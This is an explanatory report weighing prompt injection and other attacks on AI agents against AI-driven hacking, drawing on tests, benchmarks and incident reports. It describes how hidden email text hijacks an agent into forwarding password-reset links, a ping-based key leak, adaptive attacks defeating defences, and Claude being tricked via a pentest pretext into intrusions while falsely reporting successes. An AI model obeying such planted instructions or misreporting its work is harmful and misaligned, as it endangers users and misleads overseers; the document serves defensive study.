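# Attacks on AI systems and attacks by AI: which is the bigger near-term cyber problem?

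## The two kinds of attack and the case for putting each first

Artificial intelligence has changed cybersecurity in two ways. Businesses now run software built on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and attackers have begun to target that software. Attackers also use these models to break into ordinary computers and deceive people. Security specialists disagree about which danger defenders should deal with first in the two years or so after December 2026.

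An attack on an AI system targets a model, its data, or an application or agent built on it. In an attack by AI, AI does or assists the attacker's work, whatever the target. An attack can be both, for example if an attacker uses one model to trick another. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) covers AI as an attacker's tool, a defender's tool and a target, and points out that the three overlap.

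### What each attack looks like

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools. For example, an agent might have tools to read its owner's mailbox and send mail, and its owner might ask it every morning to summarize new messages. An attacker requests a password reset for the owner's account at an online shop, so the shop emails the owner a reset link. The attacker then sends the owner another email. Most of it looks like a newsletter, but one paragraph, perhaps in white type on a white background, is an instruction for the agent to forward any password-reset message to an outside address.

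The next morning, the agent calls its reading tool. The surrounding software pastes the text of every new message, including the attacker's, below the owner's request and passes it all to the model. The model continues this text, and if it does so the way the attacker hopes, it produces a call to the sending tool to email the reset link to the attacker. The software carries out the call because the agent has permission to send mail. The owner receives a summary, and the attacker uses the link to take over the account without guessing a password or finding a bug in the mail server.

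This is prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to follow instructions by placing them in the text it reads. It is called "indirect" when the instructions arrive in a document, web page or message, as they did here. The attacker then did harm through tool misuse, which means causing an agent to use its legitimate access for a harmful action. In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, corrupting the data that a model learns from or looks up so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. For example, an attacker could put false bank details in the files that an invoicing agent consults.

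An attack by AI doesn't require the victim to use AI. Suppose an attacker targets a company with an agentic offensive framework, software that lets a language model run hacking tools in sequence with little human direction. The model scans the company's internet addresses, and one server's reply includes the version number of its file-transfer program. The model matches that version to a flaw that the vendor announced and patched five months ago, but the company never installed the patch. The model adapts some published attack code, runs it, reads the error message, corrects the code and tries again until it controls the server. It then starts searching the server for passwords to the next machine. The flaw would have been a zero-day if no fix had existed when an attacker first exploited it. Attacks by AI also include AI-enabled fraud, which uses AI-written messages, cloned voices or fake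 video to deceive people.

### The case for attacks on AI systems

People who would put attacks on AI first start from a flaw that nobody knows how to remove, which is that large language models mix data with commands. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier groups it with older flaws that have the same cause, such as SQL injection. In that attack, someone types a database command into a web form that expects a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a "prepared statement", in which the program sends the database its command first, with blanks, and supplies the values separately, so the database never treats a value as a command.

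A language model has no separate input for data. The developer's instructions, the owner's request and the attacker's email all become one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes the next token from the entire sequence. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to discount any orders between them. This makes the model less likely to follow those orders, but it is only a learned tendency, and an attacker can keep rewording the email until the model obeys. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the rules in the software around it.

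The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, takes much the same view. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, it likens a language model to a "confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its authority for them. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's warning that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

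A permanent flaw can still be a minor one, depending on what the model can reach. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives the best-known rule of thumb: an agent becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way of sending data out. The email agent has all three, because the mailbox is private, anybody can write to it, and the agent can send email. The theft fails if any one of the three is removed.

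The way out is usually the easiest to close. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison praises OpenAI's Lockdown Mode of June 2026, which limits the network requests through which ChatGPT could leak data. But ways out are easy to overlook. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable, without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that `ping` triggers. The trifecta also covers only data theft, and an agent that can make payments or delete files can do damage without leaking anything.

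The other half of the case is that companies keep giving agents more to do. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, rate agents on seven features, including how much outside text they take in, how long their memory lasts and whether they plan their own steps. More freedom on any of these makes an agent more useful but also gives an attacker more places to start. Defences have not kept up. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of 98 sources, lists 284 distinct attacks on agents and 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard meant to stop it. Researchers had directly assessed only 278 of those pairings and found strong coverage in 32.

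Some of this may soon be out of date. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its newest models had resisted every injection attempt in a test of Claude Code that it had commissioned. Willison would like to believe the result but wants more independent confirmation. He also doubts that any such filter could catch an innocent-looking software package whose setup instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious one.

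### What the OWASP lists rank

People arguing for this side often cite the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranking of security risks for software that uses large language models (LLMs). It is published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit. OWASP (2026) says the current edition is the work of hundreds of experts and was tested against thousands of incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and then "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Supply chain risks come fourth and data and model poisoning fifth. The rest are unbounded consumption (running up the victim's computing bill, for instance), misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in the databases that models search,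 and improper handling of model output.

Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote still made up three-quarters of the score.

That weighting matters a good deal, because prompt injection would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That could be right, but the count would also be low if criminals had easier ways to make money. We can't tell which from the records, partly because a vulnerability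 database lists reported flaws whether or not a criminal ever used them. The evidence for excessive agency is stronger. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, which backs the project, says it is the risk on which the experts and the record agree most clearly.

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, eight months before it brought incident data into its LLM list. The agentic list ranks risks specific to software that acts on its own, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives goal hijacking and rogue agents as examples.

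Neither list can show that attacks on AI outweigh other cyber risks, because both rank only risks inside AI applications. They are useful to people who work on those applications, but they exclude threats such as an unpatched mail server or a phone call to the finance department in a cloned voice.

### The case for attacks by AI

The opposing case starts from legacy IT, meaning conventional software, servers, networks and accounts, often old and poorly patched. Every company has these, whether or not it runs AI agents. Much of this equipment has publicly known flaws, and repairs are slow. In *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* (2025), Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, cites an estimate that hospitals take 471 days on average to deploy a fix. She contrasts this with AI agents that found previously unknown flaws in heavily tested open-source software, often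 for a few dollars each.

Until recently, organisations that patched late had some protection because there were more flaws than skilled attackers able and willing to exploit them. If AI makes flaws easy to exploit, that protection will disappear. The NCSC estimates that AI already lets attackers do reconnaissance and find flaws in minutes rather than weeks. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the agency has warned of a "patch wave", in which new flaws come to light faster than most organisations can fix them.

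Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that attackers stand to gain more from AI than defenders because attack work has a clear signal of success, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An automated system can check whether an exploit worked or whether malware contacted its operator's server, and try again if it didn't. Defenders often have no such signal, since a quiet week may mean that a new rule worked or that nobody attacked.

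Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack just doesn't work, but defenders change live systems, where a bad patch can cut off remote access for the whole staff and a bad firewall rule can stop the business from trading. So a human has to weigh each defensive step and take responsibility for it. Chismon remarked that an outage caused by a company's own defenders looks to its board much like an attack, except that the board can reprimand the defenders.

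This argument is about how organisations work, so a more capable model does not by itself resolve the problem. Defenders can still use AI cautiously, for example to summarise threat reports for human analysts. But the two dangers are connected, because a defender who overcomes the problem by giving an agent wide powers over the network also creates a very attractive target for attacks on AI systems.

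In June 2026 the National Academies similarly concluded that advances in AI are likely to favour attackers in the near term. Finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving people are easy to compress into fewer steps. Checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing patches are harder to compress because they involve many people and systems that have to keep working in the meantime. Over a longer period, the National Academies expect that continuous, AI-driven defence could reverse this advantage. Co-author Paul England called the longer-term outlook "cautiously optimistic" (Galvin, 2026, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*). These conclusions rest on expert judgement rather than measurement, and the National Academies concede that there is no widely accepted way to measure these capabilities. They also call the security of AI systems themselves essential.

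There is some evidence on the other side. In September 2025, the US think tank CNAS judged that AI had on balance helped defenders so far, but warned against assuming this would last. Martin notes that software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026, but no one had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Attackers may just need time to catch up, or difficulty finding flaws may never have held most of them back.

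The arguments from Chismon and the National Academies compare attackers with defenders, but they don't rule out that the attackers' best target will be the new agents. The case for putting attacks by AI first therefore also depends on ordinary systems holding far more worth stealing than agents can reach. That is probably true for most organisations in December 2026, but it becomes less true each time one of them connects an agent to its mail, code or bank account.

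### Where Dawn Song stands

Either side could quote Song, who co-directs the Berkeley Center for Responsible Decentralized Intelligence (Berkeley RDI). Her group's *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) draws on benchmarks, a literature review, experiments and a survey of experts to compare how much AI helps attackers and defenders. It concludes that AI's capabilities and uses in attack are ahead of those in defence. Most of the experts expected AI to keep helping attackers more, but by a shrinking margin. Song also said in the November 2025 talk that AI can help attackers more in the near term, because they need only one attack that works while defenders must fix every bug. Defenders can't easily keep the good tools to themselves either, because a technique that finds flaws for one side will often find them for the other.

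Yet Song also co-authored the Kim and Liu survey of attacks on agents. The abstract for Song and White's talk *Towards Building Safe & Secure Agentic AI* describes "fundamentally new security risks" from agents, including prompt injection and memory poisoning. An earlier talk, *Impact of Frontier AI in the Landscape of Cyber Security* (Song, 2025), raised both concerns, saying that AI could lower the cost of attacks and also widen the attack surface.

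Song's preferred remedy reflects this. She argues for software that is secure by construction, with AI helping to write code and to prove mathematically that it has the required properties. The Berkeley paper asks for provably secure AI agents as well as agents that defend. Song has compared attackers with defenders, but she has not compared attacks on AI with attacks by AI, and her work does not put her on either side of that question. Other specialists also worry about both. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Eric Rescorla (2026) discusses inputs that attackers craft to control AI systems and, in the next sentence, attackers' own use of AI.

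### What "bigger" can mean

Part of the disagreement is over what "bigger" means. If it means the number of attacks, attacks by AI far outnumber attacks on AI systems, because the definition includes every fraudulent email that a criminal polished with a chatbot. Many of those emails would have been sent anyway. Counting only the attacks that AI made possible gives a much smaller and far less certain figure.

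The amount of money lost is a different measure from the number of attacks, since a million scam messages may bring in less than one lucrative break-in. In September 2025, Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars through prompt injection, but worried that people would ignore the problem until somebody did.

Past losses are a poor guide to the worst plausible case. One hidden instruction might work on every copy of a popular agent at once, and one zero-day discovered by AI might let attackers into every copy of a popular server program. People therefore rely on tests. Some measure an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. Others let an AI act freely in a cyber range, a simulated network built for testing attackers and defenders.

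The two problems can also be compared by how fast they are growing. Agents with real powers are new, so attacks on them can double several times and still be few. A 10% rise in attacks by AI could add more victims than all those doublings. Over two years, faster growth is a reason to put the smaller problem first only if that problem is on course to overtake the larger one, or if defences against it take so long to build that work has to start before it overtakes.

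## What controlled tests show about hijacking AI and about hacking with it

In controlled tests, researchers have counted how often malicious text hijacks a model and how often a model with hacking tools breaks into its target.

### Published defences against persistent attackers

Designers of defences against prompt injection often report that almost no attacks get through. Many of those figures come from replaying a fixed list of old attacks, but a real attacker whose message failed would try a different one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences using attacks that adapt to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden material out of a model.

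An adaptive attack is a loop in which a program proposes some text, scores how the defended model responds, and uses the score to propose better text. In one version, the team trained a language model to write the attacks. In another, a program kept the most promising texts and mutated them. The team also held an online contest with more than 500 people. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences, although most of their designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

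Some of the defences only change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks beat two of these as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. Training a model to resist injections worked no better. Fixed attacks beat one such model 2% of the time, and adaptive attacks beat it 96% of the time. Of four filters that scan text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the other failed 71% of the time. On a subset of scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the human contestants collectively broke every one, while the search broke 69%.

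These attackers could use as much computing power as they wanted, and the automated attack on the filters could see each filter's confidence score. A criminal who emails a stranger's assistant has no such feedback. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks. None of the 12 defences limits what an agent is permitted to do, so the results don't count against limiting permissions, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends.

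Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or universities, and one worked at a security start-up. The AI companies have an interest in how safe models look, but here their staff reported bad news, including that Google's own Model Armor was among the filters they broke.

### How often agents obey hidden instructions

The largest public measurement comes from a contest run by Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use business tools, write code or operate a computer screen. To win, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the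 agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Even 0.5% is not very reassuring if attackers can easily make many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In the contest, successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate as people made more attempts.

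Contestants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas real attackers usually have to guess at both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn to work, not an estimate of how often attacks occur in the real world. The co-authors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes.

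The models in that study are now old. Gray Swan kept rerunning the contest through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the latest version has $300,000 in prizes, up from $40,000 in the published round.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports results for 22 current models. PromptArmor took long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and added attacks based on ones that its staff had discovered, with goals that included stealing data and planting ransomware. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. The rate fell to 33.3% for Grok 4.7, but newer models were not always safer. For the Chinese model Kimi,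 the rate rose from 31.4% for K3 to 50.0% for K3.1 Pro.

PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and advertises that its test breaks leading models more often than any other test, so it has a commercial reason to make them look weak. Its 10.0% figure for Claude Fable 5.2 also differs sharply from the commissioned test, in which Anthropic's newest models resisted every attempt. Both results can be right because the attacks, tasks and software around the model all differed. A buyer can't tell from either number how an agent will behave in a particular office.

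### When more training examples help less

Developers often harden a model by collecting attacks that work and training it to resist them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker the company built for this purpose, partly because its latest models already scored near the maximum on commonly used robustness tests.

*PIPETTE* (Asokan, 2026) reports an experiment, by a team from universities in Canada, China and Sweden, in which training a model on more attacks didn't make it safer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) gives the figures. Two automated tools attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and one found 7,132 working attacks while the other found 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies. The worst of these hijacked the copy trained on 7,132 attacks in 47.5%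 of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on 4,282.

This is probably because a tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it with different wording, so the model trains on thousands of versions of a few attacks and learns little about the rest. The team's system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the tasks.

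The copy trained on more examples was easier to hijack than the other copy, but not easier than a model with no such training. The percentages come from only 40 tasks, all chosen because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained model, so the gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. Chance could explain much of that gap, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The result is a good reason to ask a vendor that boasts of thousands of attacks how many different techniques its testers tried.

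### AI as the attacker, from known flaws to live networks

Research on attacks by AI has moved much faster. In April 2024, Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. A "one-day" is a publicly known flaw that some users haven't patched. They gave GPT-4 a command line, a web browser, web search and the public description of each of 15 flaws. It exploited 87% of them. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 had to find the flaws itself before it could exploit them, and it succeeded with only one of the 15 (7%).

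The security researcher Chris Rohlf disputed the word "autonomously". He pointed out that working attack code for many of the flaws was easy to find online and that the agent could search the web, so GPT-4 may have been copying. The team had withheld its prompts, saying OpenAI had asked it to, so outsiders couldn't settle the matter. Rohlf's objection is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4 had the skills of a hacker, but it matters less to a company with an unpatched server, since copied code works just as well. Later in 2024 the same group reported much better results without descriptions of the flaws, using a planner agent that sent specialist agents after different types of flaw.

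CyberGym, a benchmark from Dawn Song's group at Berkeley, made such tests much larger, with 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. An AI agent receives the unpatched code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it, which is only a step towards taking over a machine. In the first version, in mid-2025, the best combination of agent and model succeeded about 12% of the time. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 83% for Claude Mythos Preview. The leaderboard has since become harder to interpret as a measure of AI. TrendAI, a security vendor that advertises a first place on it, used no AI for nearly a third of its exploits.

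ARTEMIS, an agent system built by researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan, faced a more realistic test in late 2025. It competed with ten professional penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report how, on a live university network of about 8,000 computers. ARTEMIS came second overall, with nine valid flaws found and 82% of its reports correct. One version cost about $18 an hour to run, far less than a professional. But it raised more false alarms than the humans and did poorly with software that needs a mouse and a screen. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally block.

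Google's Big Sleep uses the same skills for defence. In 2024 it found a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database program built into a huge number of phones and applications, and the developers fixed it before an official release. In July 2025, Google said Big Sleep had helped it find another SQLite flaw that attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. Both flaws were in real software rather than test exercises, so they show AI can find zero-days before criminals exploit them. Google sells security services and chose which successes to announce, so we can't tell from its announcements how often Big Sleep fails.

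By mid-2026, models could carry out many parts of an attack but could not reliably combine them. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that leading systems missed hidden entry points, struggled with long sequences of steps after the first break-in, and left signs that could alert defenders. Results also varied widely from run to run.

The next generation was much stronger. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on challenges Irregular rated easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the ratings are evidently rough. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite".

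### Zero Energy

The most striking result so far came on 1 December 2026 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route for the attacker to find. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. AISI doesn't sell security products, but SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises ranges of this type to other customers.

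The network had separate sections for general business, management and research. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and software that checks for malware. Each model started on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no login. AISI's only instruction was to recover the stored, scrambled form of the research section's main administrator password, which would give the model control of the Windows systems there.

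GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The headline figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 were for the fastest run. Both successful models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

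AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the new tests at the first attempt (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). No model had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended network, until April.

The test had important limits. Automated security software was running, but no human or AI defenders were watching for intruders or responding to them, so AISI can't tell whether the models would have escaped notice on a live network. AISI had also turned off the safeguards OpenAI applies to the public versions. One Windows protection for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent patches. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud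 services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer mistakes to exploit.

A configuration error may matter most, because it let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the machines at its edge. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, the models began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that AI can take over a well-designed network from that position, but much weaker evidence that it can break in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. It calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because bigger budgets, better software around the model or human help might improve the results.

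The NCSC responded the same day with Peter Haigh's blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes its main conclusions. The agency considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's security standards. It expects defenders could detect such attacks, which helps only if they respond in time. It does not think the result proves that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

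OpenAI can restrict who uses its models for hacking, but nobody can enforce such limits on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. AISI estimates four to six months, and the NCSC expects comparable ability to reach open models during 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would mean an open model of similar ability arrives between March and June 2027. A sudden jump in ability may take more or less time to copy than the average lag, but even twice the delay would fall within two years.

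### Why the two sets of results can't be ranked

GPT-6 Astra appears in both sets of tests. PromptArmor's attacks hijacked it in 7.6% of cases, and the model took over Zero Energy in every run that finished. The ratio of these two rates doesn't measure how dangerous the model is as an attacker compared with as a target.

The 7.6% is the share of cases in which malicious text led an agent to do harm during an office task. The 100% is the share of runs in which a model took over one unguarded network after many hours. The testers also chose the difficulty. PromptArmor looked for attacks that work on leading models, and AISI tried to build a network that would be hard to take over. Weaker attacks or a harder network would change these numbers without changing the danger to anyone.

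Both sets of tests show what attacks are possible, but not how often attackers carry them out or how much they harm victims. The $168 for a typical Zero Energy run is only the attacker's computing bill. An injection that costs almost nothing to send could expose a whole mailbox or just mark one email as read.

Attackers may not need the abilities that the hardest tests measure. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security evaluations. Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Criminals have little reason to pay for original security research while they can still get into so many networks with leaked passwords.

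## What recorded attacks show

Records of real attacks can show who uses these techniques, against whom and with what result. The record of attacks by AI is much longer than that of attacks on AI systems. It has changed a great deal since 2024, when the companies that could see most of the misuse thought AI added little to what attackers could already do.

### From research assistant to intruder

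In February 2024, OpenAI closed accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), they mostly used its models to look up public information, translate documents and fix code. The company concluded that the models offered such groups only "limited, incremental capabilities". Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), which covers the same investigation, describes a Russian military intelligence group asking about satellite communications and radar, and the Iranian group drafting an email to lure prominent feminists to a website it controlled. Microsoft had seen no significant attacks that relied on the models.

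In its March 2026 follow-up, Microsoft described attackers using AI at many stages of their work, although people still chose the targets and made the main decisions. OpenAI's October 2026 threat report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, is about Russian and Iranian propaganda rather than hacking. But two weeks later, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI warned that defenders had only "a limited opportunity" to prepare before advanced hacking ability spreads widely. That conclusion would have been hard to draw from the evidence of 2024.

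Much of the change came in 2025. Google identified the first malware that calls a language model while it runs, for example to disguise its own code, but described the technique as "still nascent". Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described a more alarming case, in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and threatened to publish it. Claude searched for weak points, collected passwords and helped decide which files to take. It also studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000, and wrote the ransom notes.

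In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying operation it had detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defences, and they split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped networks, wrote exploit code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found by intelligence value.

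Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve a move from scanning to exploitation. The group got into only a handful of its targets. Claude also falsely reported successes, such as passwords that didn't work and "secret" findings that were already public. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because the operators had to check the results. The obstacle is probably smaller than it sounds, since trying a password takes seconds.

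### What the sceptics got right

Many security specialists didn't believe the November account, or didn't think it mattered much. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders could look for in their own logs. He also pointed out that the attackers had used ordinary open-source tools, which existing defences should catch. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why models would obey these attackers 90% of the time when everyone else got refusals and made-up answers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused those behind such warnings of trying to frighten politicians into regulating open models out of existence.

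Tentler's objection did not hold up over the following year. By November 2026, government agencies in Britain, Switzerland and Italy, which have no AI models to sell, had reported attackers using AI agents to break into systems. Beaumont's point about ordinary tools has held up well, since the same agencies described attackers using publicly available software and exploiting familiar weaknesses. These later attacks make Anthropic's account more plausible, but because the indicators are missing, outsiders still can't check what happened in that operation.

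Anthropic has since published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that dangerous attackers now differ from the rest in how well they get AI to coordinate the steps of an attack, rather than in their own technical skill. This evidence also comes from the vendor, but it draws on far more than one operation.

### Attacks by AI in 2026

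Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that criminals had a zero-day exploit that the company believed AI had helped develop, the first it had identified. The exploit let an attacker with a valid password skip the second login check in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. Its script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of a language model's output. Google also noted that the flaw was a contradiction in the tool's logic, a type of error that models are good at spotting and conventional scanners tend to miss.

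This is good evidence that AI wrote the script, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. We don't know of any victims. The criminals had planned to attack many organisations at once, but Google warned the software's maker and thinks it may have stopped them. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably hindered them.

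By September, Google had a case with a clearer result, described in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Attackers broke into a cloud system and used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass password theft campaign, all in under six hours. The title quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group. However, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) notes that Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

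That changed with Google's next report, on 16 November. Its analysts had found an exposed server running a framework they called exploit_agent. When the maker of a popular web application announces a patch, exploit_agent compares the code before and after to find roughly where the flaw was. The models connected to the framework can then work out how to exploit the flaw on websites that haven't installed the patch. The framework drafts an exploit and runs it, with no human involved at any stage. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education sites as targets.

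The server held stolen data along with more conventional tools for guessing passwords and keeping control of hacked websites, so it is hard to tell how much of the data exploit_agent stole. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a comment in the settings called the project a "pilot". Not all AI-written attack code works. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, patched two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most didn't work.

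Attackers don't need fully autonomous AI to do damage quickly. In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, before a fix existed. Four days after the flaws became public, another campaign hit hundreds of organisations. Riley reports that the security company GreyNoise believes this campaign used language models to build its exploits. According to the same report, GreyNoise found that the intruders took control of one network's main administrator account within minutes.

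Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The count includes every exploited zero-day, however attackers found it, so it can't measure AI's contribution. But the increase suggests that exploitation, as well as patching, was growing in the summer of 2026.

### What British and Swiss agencies saw

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks. Most of these frameworks began as tools for professional testers, and attackers can run them cheaply on open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin (2026) says in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Artex is attracting the most attention of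 these frameworks, and that attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks was new. They included passwords that programmers had left in shared code, missing login checks and badly configured systems. The frameworks gave a typical attacker no new abilities, but they searched more thoroughly, worked faster and cost little. They were also noisy and so, for now, are easy to detect. The agency believes ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

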